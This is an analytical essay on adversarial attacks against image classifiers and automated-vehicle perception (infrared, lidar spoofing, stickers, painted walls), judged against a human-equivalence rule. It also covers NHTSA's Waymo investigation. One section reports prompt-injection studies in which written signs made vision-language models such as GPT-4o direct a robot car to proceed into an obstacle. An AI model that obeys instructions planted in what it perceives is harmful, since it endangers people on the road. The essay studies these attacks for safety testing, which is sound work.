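| Veerabadran and colleagues | About 390 per main experiment | Unlimited | 2 to 16 levels | Say which of two versions looks more like a cat, for example | 52% chose the attacker's version at 2 levels (chance 50%) |
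| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | 200 milliseconds | A total distance of 30, explained below | Name the animal, from nine options | About 90% of answers left the original category |

### Two possible answers and very little time

Nobody can calculate an attack on a human brain as they can on a program. Elsayed and colleagues therefore attacked ten image classifiers at once, hoping that a change that misled all of them would also mislead people. They put a filter in front of the classifiers to blur each picture roughly as the eye does. Each session used one pair of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Participants saw a photograph for less than a tenth of a second, followed by ten bursts of random black-and-white pattern, and then pressed one of two buttons to choose a category.

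Any noise makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested each adversarial change flipped upside down, which kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the animal. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the original change than with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues, a group that includes many of the same researchers, seem to report the same experiment and put the average difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

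In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they saw an aeroplane altered to make classifiers report a dog, and had to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attacker's answer more than half the time, but probably few of them thought they had seen a dog.

Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. They also used this unhurried judgement to define the right answer, so an unhurried person could hardly be wrong. In a later test without a time limit, again with cats and dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the attack may work partly by covering details that distinguish the two animals. This would not be surprising, because a change of 32 levels is visible on a screen.

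Their own main experiments used much smaller changes. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different category, and participants had to choose which looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 levels, people chose the version the attacker intended 52% of the time, while a classifier not used to make the attack chose it 85.3% of the time.

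Guessing alone gives 50%, so these percentages understate the difference between people and classifiers. A person who followed the attack on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 52%. A classifier would have to follow it on about 71% of trials to score 85.3%. The human bias grew with the size of the change, but when people only had to classify a single attacked picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. These results show that people are sensitive to the attacker's changes but that this sensitivity seldom decides what they think they are looking at, so a manufacturer could not use the results to excuse a car that misread a sign.

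### Guessing what the machine will say

Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had given surprising names to some pictures and asked them to guess the names. In the first of eight experiments, the pictures were 48 meaningless patterns with machine labels such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". Participants chose between the machine's label and a random one from the same set, and picked the machine's label 74% of the time. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them matched the machine more often than chance.

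Dujmović and colleagues objected to this last way of counting. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who clicks at random matches the machine about once. The method counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one. By that measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would have "agreed". The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance. That average hardly changed when participants were asked to label the pictures themselves instead of guessing the machine's answer.

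Researchers also suspected that participants were eliminating labels by colour and shape. For example, the machine had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano". A randomly chosen alternative label is easy to reject, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp could all contain an orange curve. When the alternatives were chosen to fit the picture in this way, participants' agreement with the machine fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. Another experiment used pictures that had fooled at least nine of ten classifiers, and people choosing among similar labels agreed with the machines slightly less often than chance.

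The reply weakens the claim that people and classifiers process these patterns alike. Zhou and Firestone's test with altered handwritten digits is more relevant to road signs, since they give the example of an attacker altering a 45 sign so that a machine reads it as 75. They asked participants to pick the machine's answer from a list that left out the true digit. Participants were right 16% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Even a perfect score would not have excused the machine's error, because someone can read a 4 correctly and still guess that the machine called it a 9.

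Zhou and Firestone make much the same distinction. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and people have separate concepts for the two. Like an ordinary classifier, the participants had to choose the best label from a list.

### Changes that make people misread a picture

Gaziv and colleagues obtained a far larger effect by attacking classifiers that had undergone *adversarial training*, in which a classifier learns to give the original answer even when its training pictures have been altered to mislead it. Such a classifier is harder to mislead, and when an attack does succeed, the altered picture often looks like the wrong category to people too. This is probably because the classifier has learned to ignore faint speckle, so an attacker has to add something closer to real fur or a real claw.

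The researchers scaled colour values from 0 to 1 and measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in those values. Their pictures were 224 pixels square, so the largest possible distance between two of them is about 388, and two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Most attacks stayed within a distance of 30. A change of that size, spread evenly, shifts every colour value by about 20 of the 255 levels. An attacker could also concentrate it in one spot and turn a black patch 17 pixels square completely white, which would be easy to see. A change that is small by this measure can therefore look more like tape on a sign than the faint speckle of the earlier attacks.

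Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. When the altered picture was at a distance of 30 from the original, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attacker aimed at a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made to fool an ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people. People still usually needed a change about twice as large as the adversarially trained classifier did before they misread the picture equally often.

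Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the brief exposure does not explain these errors. The errors are the clearest evidence against treating people as a perfectly stable reference, but they don't show that an attack on any particular car will also mislead drivers, because the effect depended on which classifier the attacker used. Changes that people ignore may mislead a car with weaker software, and the human-equivalence rule does not excuse that failure just because other changes would have fooled people.

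Later work has reported similar cases with smaller perturbations. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), an attack limited to 8 levels made both a robust group of classifiers and human observers call a house a road, and another made a sea look like a mountain. The paper calls such cases "not infrequent" but gives no rate.

People also disagree about pictures close to the boundary between two categories. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used classifiers to generate such pictures, including mixtures of crab and insect, and tried to steer individual participants towards particular answers. The model that predicted participants' answers became about 2% more accurate when it was tuned to an individual participant, so some of the disagreement seems to come from stable differences between people.

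### When the original label no longer fits

If an attack makes people see a different animal, a benchmark that uses the original label will count their answer as wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often this happens on CIFAR-10, the collection of small, blurry photographs that Hu and colleagues also used. The standard attack on CIFAR-10 can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, on the assumption that so small a change cannot alter what a picture shows.

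Their best classifier was right on 7,371 of the 10,000 attacked pictures. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 it got wrong. A picture counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label or if one person gave it with high confidence. 727 pictures were invalid by this rule. In 39% of those, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong label, and the rest showed no clear object.

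The researchers estimated average human accuracy at 90.46% by assuming that people would have read the other 7,371 pictures correctly. Nobody checked those pictures, so 90.46% is an upper estimate. A regulator who required 95% accuracy under this attack would be asking for more than these people achieved. A classifier that saw exactly as people do would also fail, because its answer would count as wrong whenever it agreed with people about a picture whose appearance had changed.

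The human ceiling depends on which classifier the images were designed to fool. The attacker designed these to fool one unusually robust classifier, and Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on less robust ones would leave more of the original labels recognizable to people. Making the software more robust could therefore make later attacks harder for people too, so a tester would have to measure the ceiling again for each system.

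Invalid pictures account for just over a quarter of the classifier's errors. The classifier failed on 26.3% of the 10,000 pictures. If we count only its failures on valid pictures, as the excess failure rate would, 1,902 failures remain, or 19.0% of all the pictures.

Both the 90% and the 19% depend on a very small group of raters, all from the team. The validity rule is also lenient, since one confident rater is enough to make a picture valid even if the other two see something else. Many more pictures would probably be invalid if 95% of people had to read them correctly. Some pictures may have been unclear even before the attack, since the paper's figures imply that the raters misread more than a tenth of the unattacked versions.

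The classifier's 73.71% accuracy under attack was the record for this benchmark in 2024, up from 71.07%. It scored 93.68% on clean pictures. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises its accuracy under attack to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap is about 17 points either way.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves that predict accuracy from the classifier's size and the amount and quality of its training data. The curves levelled off near 90%, close to the human estimate. Reaching that level with existing methods would have taken about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The researchers conclude that the field needs better training methods and designs more than it needs larger classifiers.

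The title of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) presents adversarial examples as a problem still to be solved. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons generally found systematic differences between people and models, with or without a time limit. None of these benchmark scores measures the accuracy of a car's perception system, which must interpret street scenes and often uses several sensors.

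### From the screen to the road

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) showed 121 people ordinary signs and images made by several attack methods. The attacker wanted an image that the car's software would take for a traffic sign but people would not. For the paper's own method, 21% of participants perceived the image as a normal sign. For an older method's image with the word "STOP" added, 68% identified it as a stop sign. The paper suggests that people recognise signs mainly by their text.

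Because 21% of participants were fooled by the image, a test that counts only images that at least 95% of drivers judge correctly would exclude it. A car that obeyed the image would then commit no violation, even though most participants were not fooled. The participants judged images in a survey, so the share of drivers who would stop for such an image at the roadside could be quite different.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested an attack that arranges shadows to leave a bright strip on the road, resembling a lane marking. Participants watched simulated driving videos with and without these strips, on a clear day and on a recently wet road. On the study's measure of how well the strips escaped attention, they scored 85% on the wet road and 80% on the clear day, so most participants apparently did not find them suspicious. The paper relates this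 result to cars in which a driver is supposed to supervise the system and intervene.

A person can fail to notice an attack and still read the scene correctly. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) studies attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. Participants who knew that some pictures were altered identified 42% of the altered ones at 16 levels and 27.4% at 8 levels. Those who missed an alteration may still have seen exactly what the original picture showed, which would be a correct reading under the human-equivalence rule.

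The size of the change to an image largely determines how much of the laboratory evidence carries over to driving. People's resistance to very small changes probably carries over, because participants who had time and a free choice of answer mostly read such pictures correctly, and a driver approaching a sign usually has seconds to read it. The bias that Elsayed and colleagues found after a 63-millisecond glimpse is therefore poor evidence that a driver would misread the sign. It might be more relevant to a driver who glances up from the dashboard, but the draft British principles refer to an attentive driver.

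The misidentifications are harder to attribute to short viewing times. Gaziv and colleagues found little change at viewing times up to 800 milliseconds, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that people may not work out the original category even with extra time. But the participants looked at one fixed picture, whereas a driver sees a sign grow and change angle as the car approaches, and a change that looks like a different symbol from 50 m may look like tape from 15 m. An attacker at the roadside also cannot set every colour value that reaches the driver's eye. According to Zhou and Firestone, a slight rotation or rescaling usually undoes the faintest attacks even for a machine, so a practical attack on a car is likely to be visible.

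Expectations about roads could help the driver or the attacker. In the animal experiments, a crab was as plausible as a dog. On the road, the surroundings can make a driver doubt a false reading, as with the 80 sign outside a school. But a false lane marking lies where drivers expect a marking. The shadow study cannot show whether careful and competent drivers would follow it or keep to the real lane, because its participants watched videos instead of driving.

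## Physical attacks sorted by what a driver could see

The human-equivalence rule depends on what a careful and competent driver would make of the scene, so this section sorts physical attacks by what such a driver could see. In the laboratory, people look at altered pictures on a screen, but a roadside attacker has to work with light, stickers, paint and print, and a passing driver may see all of it or none of it.

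| Attack | What the driver sees | What the sensor receives | Would a careful driver be misled? | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible signals | An ordinary road | Extra light on a sign, or false or missing laser returns | No | A violation if the driver's view of the road is the comparison; otherwise often unclear |
| Meaningless patterns | A sign with stickers on it, or a dirty-looking patch of road | The same pattern | Hardly ever | A violation |
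| Pictures and text that a person would dismiss | A projected figure, a sign in an advertisement, a board with an instruction on it | The same picture or text | Seldom, given time to look | Usually a violation |
| Convincing fakes | A genuine-looking sign or an open road | The same sign or picture | Often | Excused if the driver would be misled too |

Most of the studies count an attack as a success if a program misreads a photograph or video frame. Few researchers have tried their attacks on commercially available cars, and the attacks mostly failed in the broadest of those tests.

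### Infrared light, lasers and radio waves

Camera sensors respond to some infrared light, which people cannot see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some car cameras lack one because infrared light improves their images in the dark. If someone shines an infrared pattern on a stop sign, a camera without the filter records purple or magenta marks on the sign, while a driver sees an ordinary stop sign and stops.

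Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues demonstrated this in *Invisible Reflections* (2024) with a laser up to 25 m from the sign. They drove a camera towards the sign from 12 m away at up to 13 km/h, by day and by night. With one automotive camera, research software misread speed limit signs in at least 99% of frames and stop signs in at least 80%. However, the effect could depend heavily on distance. One general-purpose object detector misread the stop sign every time from 6 m, the distance the team had designed the pattern for, but never from 4, 5 or 7 m.

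In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) used a near-infrared pattern to make programs give a wrong answer of their choosing. In one test, a program read a speed limit of 100 as 30. When they approached the signs from 30 m away at 10 and 30 km/h, the attack worked in about 80% to 99% of the frames, depending on the answer they chose. The ambient light on the sign was fairly weak, at about 1,000 lux. A sunny afternoon can bring 25,000 lux or more, which would probably make the pattern too faint to work.

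The newest infrared attack uses a spinning display that is fixed to the sign and looks almost transparent to people. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates against 12 image models from up to 20 m away. An attacker could switch the pattern on remotely for a chosen vehicle. With typical cameras, though, the attack works only at dawn or at night.

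All three teams attacked cameras connected to research models, so their results don't show what a complete commercial car would do. Such cars may be vulnerable, since Sato and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues write that the Tesla Model 3 has cameras without infrared filters. A filter would block the attack but make the camera worse in the dark.

*Lidar* measures distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker who fires laser pulses at the sensor can add false objects to its data or erase real ones. The driver cannot see these pulses because they are infrared.

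Earlier demonstrations of this attack used stationary or very slow targets no more than 15 m away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) aimed at a vehicle doing 60 km/h from 110 m away. Their attack erased objects with at least 96% success until the vehicle was 20 m away, which is about the distance it needs for braking alone. In a separate experiment, a research vehicle controlled by the driving software Autoware failed to detect a mock-up of a parked car and drove into it. That experiment took place at night on a private road at 5 km/h, and nobody has shown this crash at 60 km/h.

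False laser returns can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) did this even in urban areas and indoors, where the many fixed features usually make it difficult. Their defence compares the position from the lidar with the movement that the vehicle's motion sensors record.

Radio waves can have similar effects. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes electromagnetic interference with five commercial lidars. The interference could hide an object from 5 m away, create more than 16,000 false points in one model or switch a lidar off. Zimmer and colleagues mention earlier attacks that altered a camera's picture with ultrasound or electromagnetic interference.

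The phrase "commercial lidar" in such papers is easy to misunderstand, because a commercial sensor is only one part of a commercial car. *ATLAS* (2026) similarly involves no attack on a Waymo vehicle, although it uses the company's name. It is a benchmark that adds simulated attacks to driving data that Waymo published. It contains more than 460,000 lidar scans and is useful for comparing detection programs.

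### Two readings for senses that people lack

It is unclear how to apply the human-equivalence rule to a false lidar return, because a driver has no lidar. Whether the driver would be fooled can be read in two ways. On the *same-scene reading*, the driver looks at the same road from the same place, and the lidar is irrelevant. On the *same-disturbance reading*, something disturbs the driver's own senses the way the attack disturbed the lidar.

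An infrared attack on a camera is a good case for comparing the two readings, because a camera is enough like an eye for both to make sense. In one of Zimmer and colleagues' tests, a car approached an infrared-marked stop sign from 30 m away at 30 km/h, reaching it in 3.6 seconds. The program misclassified the stop sign as a speed limit sign in 84.5% of the frames.

On the same-scene reading, the driver sees a clean stop sign. With the delays and braking of the first UN driver model, stopping from 30 km/h takes about 16.5 m, so a driver 30 m from the sign has 1.6 seconds to read it, which is plenty for a clean sign. If the car acts on the program's usual answer and drives on, it violates the rule. Almost every misreading in this test would also count towards the excess failure rate, since careful drivers practically never misread a clean stop sign at this distance.

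On the same-disturbance reading, the tester has to decide what to do to the driver, and at least three choices are possible.

| Equivalent disturbance | Probable response of a careful driver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same marks on the sign in visible light | Reads "STOP" despite the purple marks and stops | A violation |
| Visible light that affects the eye as strongly as the infrared light affected the camera | Reads the sign if the light is weak; slows down if it is dazzling | Failing to read the sign may be excusable, but driving on is not |
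| A clear view of a speed limit sign | Drives on | Excused |

The last choice makes the rule useless because it gives the driver the machine's wrong answer instead of the disturbance that caused it, so any error would be excusable.

The first choice is the easiest to test, because a tester can show people the camera's frames. In Sato and colleagues' outdoor tests, the laser marks covered 7% to 17% of the sign, so most people could probably still read it. Kühr and colleagues have already built a visible-light version of their display for a test at the roadside.

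A failure caused by moderate infrared marks is therefore probably a violation on both readings. The readings differ when the attacker floods the sign with so much infrared light that the camera's picture no longer shows any lettering. A driver still sees a clean sign, so the failure is a violation on the same-scene reading. On the same-disturbance reading, nobody could read that picture, so failing to identify the sign is excusable, but confidently reporting a speed limit and driving on is not, because a careful driver who is dazzled slows down.

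Lidar attacks that erase objects can be judged much like this infrared flood. On the same-scene reading, the driver sees the parked car and brakes, so a vehicle that hits it breaks the rule. On the other reading, the driver faces the equivalent disturbance, a blank area in the field of view, and a careful driver would brake for that too. Software therefore fails on both readings if it treats missing laser returns as empty road, and passes on both if it detects that returns are missing and slows the vehicle.

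The two readings give opposite results for false lidar objects. Under one, the driver looks at the real road, sees that it is empty and has no reason to brake, so a vehicle that makes an emergency stop there violates the rule. Under the other, the driver sees the human equivalent of the false object, a lifelike apparition of a car, and any careful driver would brake for that. An attack on the vehicle's estimate of its own position is even harder to translate into human terms. The nearest equivalent may be a satnav that shows the wrong street, an error a driver can correct by looking out of the window.

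The law fits the same-scene reading better, because neither the draft British principles nor the test that courts apply involves imagining that the driver's eyes are injured. This does not settle whether it is sensible to hold sensors to that standard when the attack is invisible.

### Stickers, patches and marks on the road

The two readings give the same result for visible patterns, such as the tape on the stop sign, because the driver's eyes and the camera receive the same light. A car misled by such marks breaks the rule.

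*WIP* (2024), a short work-in-progress paper, describes reflective patches that affect sign recognition mainly at night, when headlights shine on them. The attack is close to invisible by day, but at night the driver would also see much of the reflected light, because the driver sits just above the headlights. The patch would look like a bright mark on the sign, and there is little reason to think it would change what the driver reads.

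Research on commercial cars began with *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. The researchers designed the alterations to be less noticeable to people. Because they tested only one system, the result could not show how many others were vulnerable.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, later tested four popular American-market cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose three published methods of using stickers to stop software from detecting a sign, all of which had worked on programs they were not designed for, and made two versions of each. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gave five combinations of car and sign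 and 30 tests. Each test had three runs at 5 mph, starting about 50 m from the sign, in bright afternoon sun.

Two of the 30 attacks (6.67%) worked, both in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The other 28 failed in every run. In the original papers, the same methods succeeded 51.6% of the time on average against unfamiliar programs. Laboratory results were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The method with the highest laboratory success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% hid the stop sign from one car in every run.

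With only three runs per test, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because the estimate counts all the cars sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands.

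The researchers found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it, which may explain the failures. When they showed one of these cars a sign for a second, removed it and waited a minute, the car still behaved as if the sign were there, and it kept the sign in memory until it had driven past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise recognise it. Making a false sign appear is easier because the attack only has to succeed once.

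Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in any given second, independently of the other seconds. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, and the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9²², or about 10%. At 30 mph, the car covers the same distance in less than 4 seconds, and the chance rises to about 66%. The low speed, which the researchers chose for safety, gave the cars many more chances to recognise the sign than they would have in ordinary traffic, so the commercial cars may be more vulnerable than the 6.67% suggests.

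Memory would also weaken some of the infrared attacks. In the 30 km/h test, the program identified the stop sign correctly in roughly one frame in six. If enough of those frames came in a row, a car with this kind of memory might store the sign and stop after all. But in Zimmer and colleagues' best run, only one frame in 163 escaped the attack, so the memory would receive very few correct frames.

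The commercial tests measured whether the car displayed the sign to its driver in time. If it failed, the driver would have missed a reminder. The same failure in a driverless vehicle could send it across a junction, although it may also have a map and better sensors.

Patterned patches on the road can affect steering directly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which such patches made automated lane-centring systems leave the lane before a human driver could have reacted. The patch looks like dirt or a repair to a driver, and a careful driver would keep to the lane, so a system that leaves it breaks the rule. The same paper mentions attacks that hid objects from a detection program more than 70% of the time but had no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. A high success rate against a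 detection program alone is therefore weak evidence of danger on the road.

Newer research studies attacks on *end-to-end planners*, programs that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on such planners using recorded driving data. With one planner, the car came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9% without the patches. On a single recorded drive, the collision rate of two planners doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%. Those percentages would fit one and two collisions in six scenes, so the doubling may rest on very few events. The patches never made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way.

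*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes patches that instead lead a vehicle along a route the attacker chooses. The researchers tested them in a driving simulator and on a small model car. A car hijacked this way might still obey every sign and avoid every pedestrian. It would violate the human-equivalence rule, since no driver would take directions from a meaningless pattern, but an examiner who judged only safety might find no fault with it.

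### Projected figures, billboards and written instructions

An attacker can also use images that mean something to people, such as a pedestrian projected onto the road or a stop sign shown in a billboard advertisement. The driver sees the same image as the camera, but knows that a sign in an advertisement is not an instruction, and will usually recognise a flat, glowing figure as a projection after a moment.

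That moment makes the rule harder to apply. A careful driver who suddenly sees a figure on a dark road may brake first and work out what it is afterwards. A car that brakes just as briefly has done what the driver might have done, but one that stays stopped in front of the projection for a minute is still making an error that the driver would have corrected. A test therefore has to compare how long the error lasts as well as whether it occurs. An image that appears too briefly for people to notice, a technique that Zimmer and colleagues mention, is an invisible attack even though it uses visible light.

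Written instructions have become a problem with *vision-language models*, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. In an experiment unrelated to driving, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) found that text drawn into a picture made GPT-4V abandon its task for another in 15.8% of attempts (*Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*).

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to vehicles. They added signs with short commands to street images and asked a driving system based on a vision-language model what the car should do. They then repeated the attack with a small robot car and printed signs. Another vehicle blocked the robot's way, and the attack succeeded if the model told the robot to proceed.

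| Test | Model | Unsafe target answer without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New street pictures | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| New street pictures | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 42% |

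Without the sign, InternVL2.5 still gave the attacker's answer in a third of the street pictures. Adding the sign raised this to 51%, an increase of only 18 percentage points. The results show that a model can read well enough to be dangerous. But both models have since been superseded and the researchers tested no commercial vehicle, so the results don't give the failure rate of any car on the road.

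A careful driver would ignore these signs. The driver would not obey a piece of cardboard that says "proceed" while pedestrians are on the crossing, and would not run into a vehicle straight ahead because of any sign. These attacks are difficult for the rule because the model did not misread anything. In one of the robot tests, GPT-4o correctly described the obstacle, read the sign and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed.

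The human-equivalence rule applies to the perception system, and on a strict view that system made no error here; the model erred in how it used what it perceived. But in vision-language models and end-to-end planners, one program both perceives the road and chooses the action, and there may be no separate description of the road for a tester to check. The tester can then only compare the action with what a driver would do. On this broader view, the robot car clearly violated the rule.

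A careful and competent driver obeys some hand-held signs, such as the "STOP" and "GO" boards that workers may hold up at roadworks in Britain. A perception system that dismissed all hand-held text would therefore fall short of this standard. To tell that a board is genuine, the driver relies on the cones, the worker's clothing and the board's position, and an attacker who copied those too would have made a convincing fake.

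The classification of an attack can also depend on which languages the driver reads. Burbano and colleagues found that instructions in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could steer the model too. To a driver who reads only English, a Chinese instruction to turn left is a meaningless pattern. A driver who reads Chinese would understand it but presumably still not turn into a crowd of pedestrians. The rule gives the same result in both cases.

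### Counterfeit signs and the painted wall

The human-equivalence rule excuses a car that obeys a well-made counterfeit sign, because a competent driver would obey it too. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the car's software, so there is no laboratory success rate to report. The rule doesn't excuse the car when a driver could tell from the surroundings that the sign is false, as with the 80 sign outside a school.

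Wang and colleagues discovered that some cars keep signs in memory. In their experiment, a genuine-looking sign stood at the roadside for a second or more and then disappeared, and three of the four cars still acted on it a minute later. Drivers remember signs too, and one who had glanced away while the sign vanished might also obey it, but one who had watched somebody carry it off would not. The camera images are the same in either case, so the tester can't apply the rule without first deciding what the driver was looking at.

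The best-known attempt to deceive a car with a whole scene is a YouTube video by the engineer Mark Rober, published in March 2025. He built a wall across a road and had it painted to look like the road beyond. A Tesla Model Y using Autopilot, its camera-based driver assistance, drove through the wall at 40 mph, according to ZME Science, while a car with lidar stopped in front of it. The wall was the last of six tests, and The Car Guide reports that the Tesla passed the test with blinding lights but failed those with fog and heavy rain, while the lidar car avoided a collision every time.

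The test conditions were disputed almost immediately. Futurism reports that the YouTuber Kevin Paffrath accused Rober of switching Autopilot off just before the impact, and alleged that Luminar, whose lidar was on the other car, was paying him. Rober replied with what he called the raw footage. Sportskeeda quotes him as writing that he did not know why Autopilot disengaged 17 frames before the car hit the wall, and that his feet were not touching the brake or the accelerator.

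It was already too late to avoid the wall when Autopilot switched off, whatever the cause, so the disengagement matters less than the argument about it suggests. Video usually runs at between 24 and 60 frames a second, so a car doing 40 mph covers between 5 and 13 m in 17 frames. It would need about 21 m to stop, even if it braked immediately at the full force of the first UN driver model.

Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025), an article on a site for Tesla enthusiasts, makes the more serious objection that any version of the system will hit the wall if a person accelerates to 40 mph manually and switches Autopilot on only at the last moment. This objection would matter if Autopilot had been on for only a second or two, but much less if it had been on for the whole approach.

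Other critics said that Rober had tested the wrong product. The blog Brad Ideas argues that nobody should expect a driver-assistance system like Autopilot to handle a painted wall, and that he should have tested the state of the art. Tesla's more advanced system at the time was Full Self-Driving, which also needed a supervising driver. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the experiment with it. Tesla Oracle reports that version 12 failed on a Model Y with an older computer, and version 13 passed. These were a few informal runs with a different wall, but they suggest that cameras alone can be enough to detect a trick like this. Rober's result therefore describes one product in early 2025 and should not be generalized to all camera-based cars.

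None of these accounts gives the distance at which a careful driver would have recognised the wall, which is the most important measurement under the human-equivalence rule. At 40 mph, the first UN driver model takes about 47 m to react and stop, so the Tesla's collision was a violation only if most careful drivers could distinguish the wall from the road at a greater distance. Viewers of the video already know there is a wall, so their confidence that they would have stopped is not good evidence.

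Drivers would probably do fairly well, because a flat picture doesn't change with the viewing angle as a real road does, and its edges rarely match the surroundings for long. But a driver on a familiar road has no reason to look for a wall. To settle the question, a tester would have to put unsuspecting drivers in front of one, preferably in a simulator for safety. An ordinary screen wouldn't be enough, because it would show the real road as a flat picture too.

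The fog and rain tests raise the same question in more ordinary conditions. A careful driver might also have failed to see a child-sized dummy in thick fog at 40 mph, but would have been driving more slowly. The rule therefore excuses the car if it covers only what a driver could see at the moment of impact, but not if it covers the whole approach, including the choice of speed.

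## How authorities compare automated vehicles with drivers after failures

After a real crash, an investigator has to ask whether a competent driver would have seen the object in time, a question that Rober's painted-wall test did not answer. American investigators have the most experience with this question, because no federal authority approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports from manufacturers and opens an investigation when it sees a pattern. It starts with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade this to an engineering analysis. The investigation can lead to a recall, which for software usually means an update.

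### Waymo's collisions with gates and chains

In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. NHTSA had 22 reports, 17 of them about collisions, according to *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025). In its opening document, NHTSA described cars that hit gates, chains and parked vehicles or appeared to disobey traffic control devices.

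NHTSA compared Waymo's vehicles with human drivers in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), a letter it sent to the company that June. The agency knew of no alleged injuries, but it wrote that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". This is very close to the human-equivalence rule. The agency was describing individual collisions, and it expected the car to avoid an object because a person could see it.

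NHTSA did not test this expectation on drivers, though a test was hardly necessary for a closed gate in daylight. But a careful driver might notice a thin chain across an unlit driveway late or not at all. NHTSA did not specify which incidents it meant by "several", so a competent driver might also have had some of the other collisions.

Some of the letter's questions were about perception. NHTSA asked whether the car had detected each actual or potential collision, and how the system handled gates that had moved since Waymo mapped the area. It also asked about normally stationary objects that the system detects as moving, such as something on a trailer. The investigation covered wrong responses to anything the system perceived as a traffic control device, including false positives, so it could have included a car that stopped for a stop sign in an advertisement.

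Waymo filed a recall on 12 May 2025 for the software on 1,212 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had cited seven of them, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine. Waymo had completed the repair before filing the recall, releasing new software on 7 November 2024 and installing it on every car by 26 December.

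Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection, without specifying which applied to which collision. The difference matters for a rule about perception, because a car that detected a chain and drove on anyway made a bad decision rather than a perceptual error. NHTSA could pursue the case without separating the two, because a competent driver would be expected to avoid a visible gate.

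The case also shows that a good average crash rate does not protect a company from a recall. If all 16 collisions happened during the 56.7 million driverless miles on which Waymo's favourable crash figures are based, they amount to about one every 3.5 million miles. Waymo discussed with NHTSA how to evaluate the comparative risk of automated vehicles, but still recalled the software to meet its reporting obligations.

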